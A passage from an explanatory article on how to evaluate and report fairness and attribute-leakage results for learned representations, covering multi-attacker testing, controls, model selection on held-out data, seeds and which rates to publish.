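The Gender Pay Gap data gave the opposite result. PFA's parity gap was only 1.3 points, but its equal-opportunity gap was 33.4 points, meaning that among people with a positive label, the model correctly classified one gender far more often than the other. The paper also gives an equalised-odds figure of 7.8 points for these data, which contradicts its own formula. The formula averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, so the figure must be at least half of 33.4, or 16.7 points.

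PFA's 97.6% accuracy on MEPS also needs an explanation. Ficiu and colleagues' differentially private models were about 85% accurate at predicting heavy use of medical care, which they define as at least ten medical visits. PFA's version of the data has 1,815 features, and some of them might count those visits. The two noise methods also reached 94% to 95%, so the data seem a more likely cause of the high accuracy than PFA's training method.

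All the attacks in the table also used only output scores, so PFA's representation remains untested.

### Testing with several new attackers

*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) is a better example of how to report leaks. Its method transforms a face-recognition network's representations to hide gender or ethnicity without retraining the network. For each finished transformation, the researchers trained four kinds of attacker: a neural network, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. They tested the attackers on people who weren't in the attackers' training data and reported the highest balanced accuracy of the four.

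Their results show that relying on a single attacker can be misleading. In one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, but a new neural network reached at least 62.2%. After linear erasure with LEACE, logistic regression scored 48.0%, but the neural network scored 96.0%, as high as without erasure. In another test, a neural network trained without correcting for unequal group sizes or rescaling its inputs put every face in the larger group. Its balanced accuracy would have been exactly 50%, which could be mistaken for perfect privacy.

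Öztürk and colleagues also compared every method with a control that ignores gender and keeps fewer numbers in the representation. At most levels of leakage, such controls recognized faces better than four published privacy methods with the same leakage. Without the control, readers might have credited those methods with hiding gender when they had mostly discarded information indiscriminately.

An attack that usually guesses wrong can still reveal a lot about the attribute. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately bad privacy tool for medical case descriptions that replaces "he" with "she" and "wife" with "husband". It misled a language model about the patient's sex in 74% of cases. Judged by attack accuracy, its output was the most private of eight versions of the text. But when the researchers told the model about the swap,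 the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%.

The trick shows up in the AUC even if nobody knows the rule. The swapped text had an AUC of 0.18, which ranked sixth of eight versions in closeness to the 0.5 of random guessing. The attacker's advantage would also expose the trick, because it allows for reversed guesses.

### Choosing models on separate data

When a developer picks the front on validation data and then tests it on new data, some of the chosen models often dominate others. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, propose reporting two versions of the front on the test data. The optimistic front assumes users pick the models that turned out well, and the pessimistic front assumes they pick the ones that turned out badly.

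They tried this with a random forest on the German credit data, using two measures of prediction quality as the goals:

| Settings tried | Hypervolume on validation data | Optimistic, on test data | Pessimistic, on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |

The longer search improved the front on the validation data but made the result of an unlucky choice of model worse. Dropping the models that do badly on the test data would hide this, and would reward a method for submitting as many models as possible. Öztürk and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison has this weakness, because they selected every front on test data. This favours methods with more settings, and TEMPER had about 30 per attribute while one older method had five.

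Random seeds cause a similar problem. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), a study of a different trade-off, retrained the models on its fronts with three seeds and found that some then dominated others. With a single seed, a configuration can reach the front by luck and displace one that is better on average. Comparing methods at a single setting doesn't avoid the problem, because fairness results can depend heavily on the setting, as *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) argues.

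### What to publish

A few raw rates let readers calculate most of the measures they might want:

- For each protected group, give the number of people, the base rate, and the true and false positive rates. Accuracy alone isn't enough. In an example from Badar, Sikdar and colleagues (2024), in *TrustFed*, 70% of labels are positive and a model says "yes" to everyone. It is 70% accurate and has no parity gap, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.
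- Name the fairness criterion used in training and selection, and report the others next to it.
- For each attack, give the true and false positive rates, or the balanced accuracy if the attribute has more than two values. Attack both the representation and the outputs, with several kinds of attacker trained after the encoder is finished. Say how much labelled data they had.
- Include the results of a constant guess and of an attacker without access to the model, to isolate what the representation adds, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) recommends.
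- Repeat each setting with several seeds and report the spread. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an audit of audio representations, also repeats its attacks on several random splits of the data.
- Choose models on data that play no part in the final test, and state how many settings each method tried.
- Publish every model on the chosen front with all its values, and, where someone has estimated the best achievable accuracy at each level of fairness, the distance from that limit.

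Readers can also use these rates to check a reported attack result without running an attack themselves. For the lender that approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group, the rates imply a parity gap of 0.16. If the private attribute is also the protected one, a reported attack advantage of 0.05 on the lender's representation must be too low.
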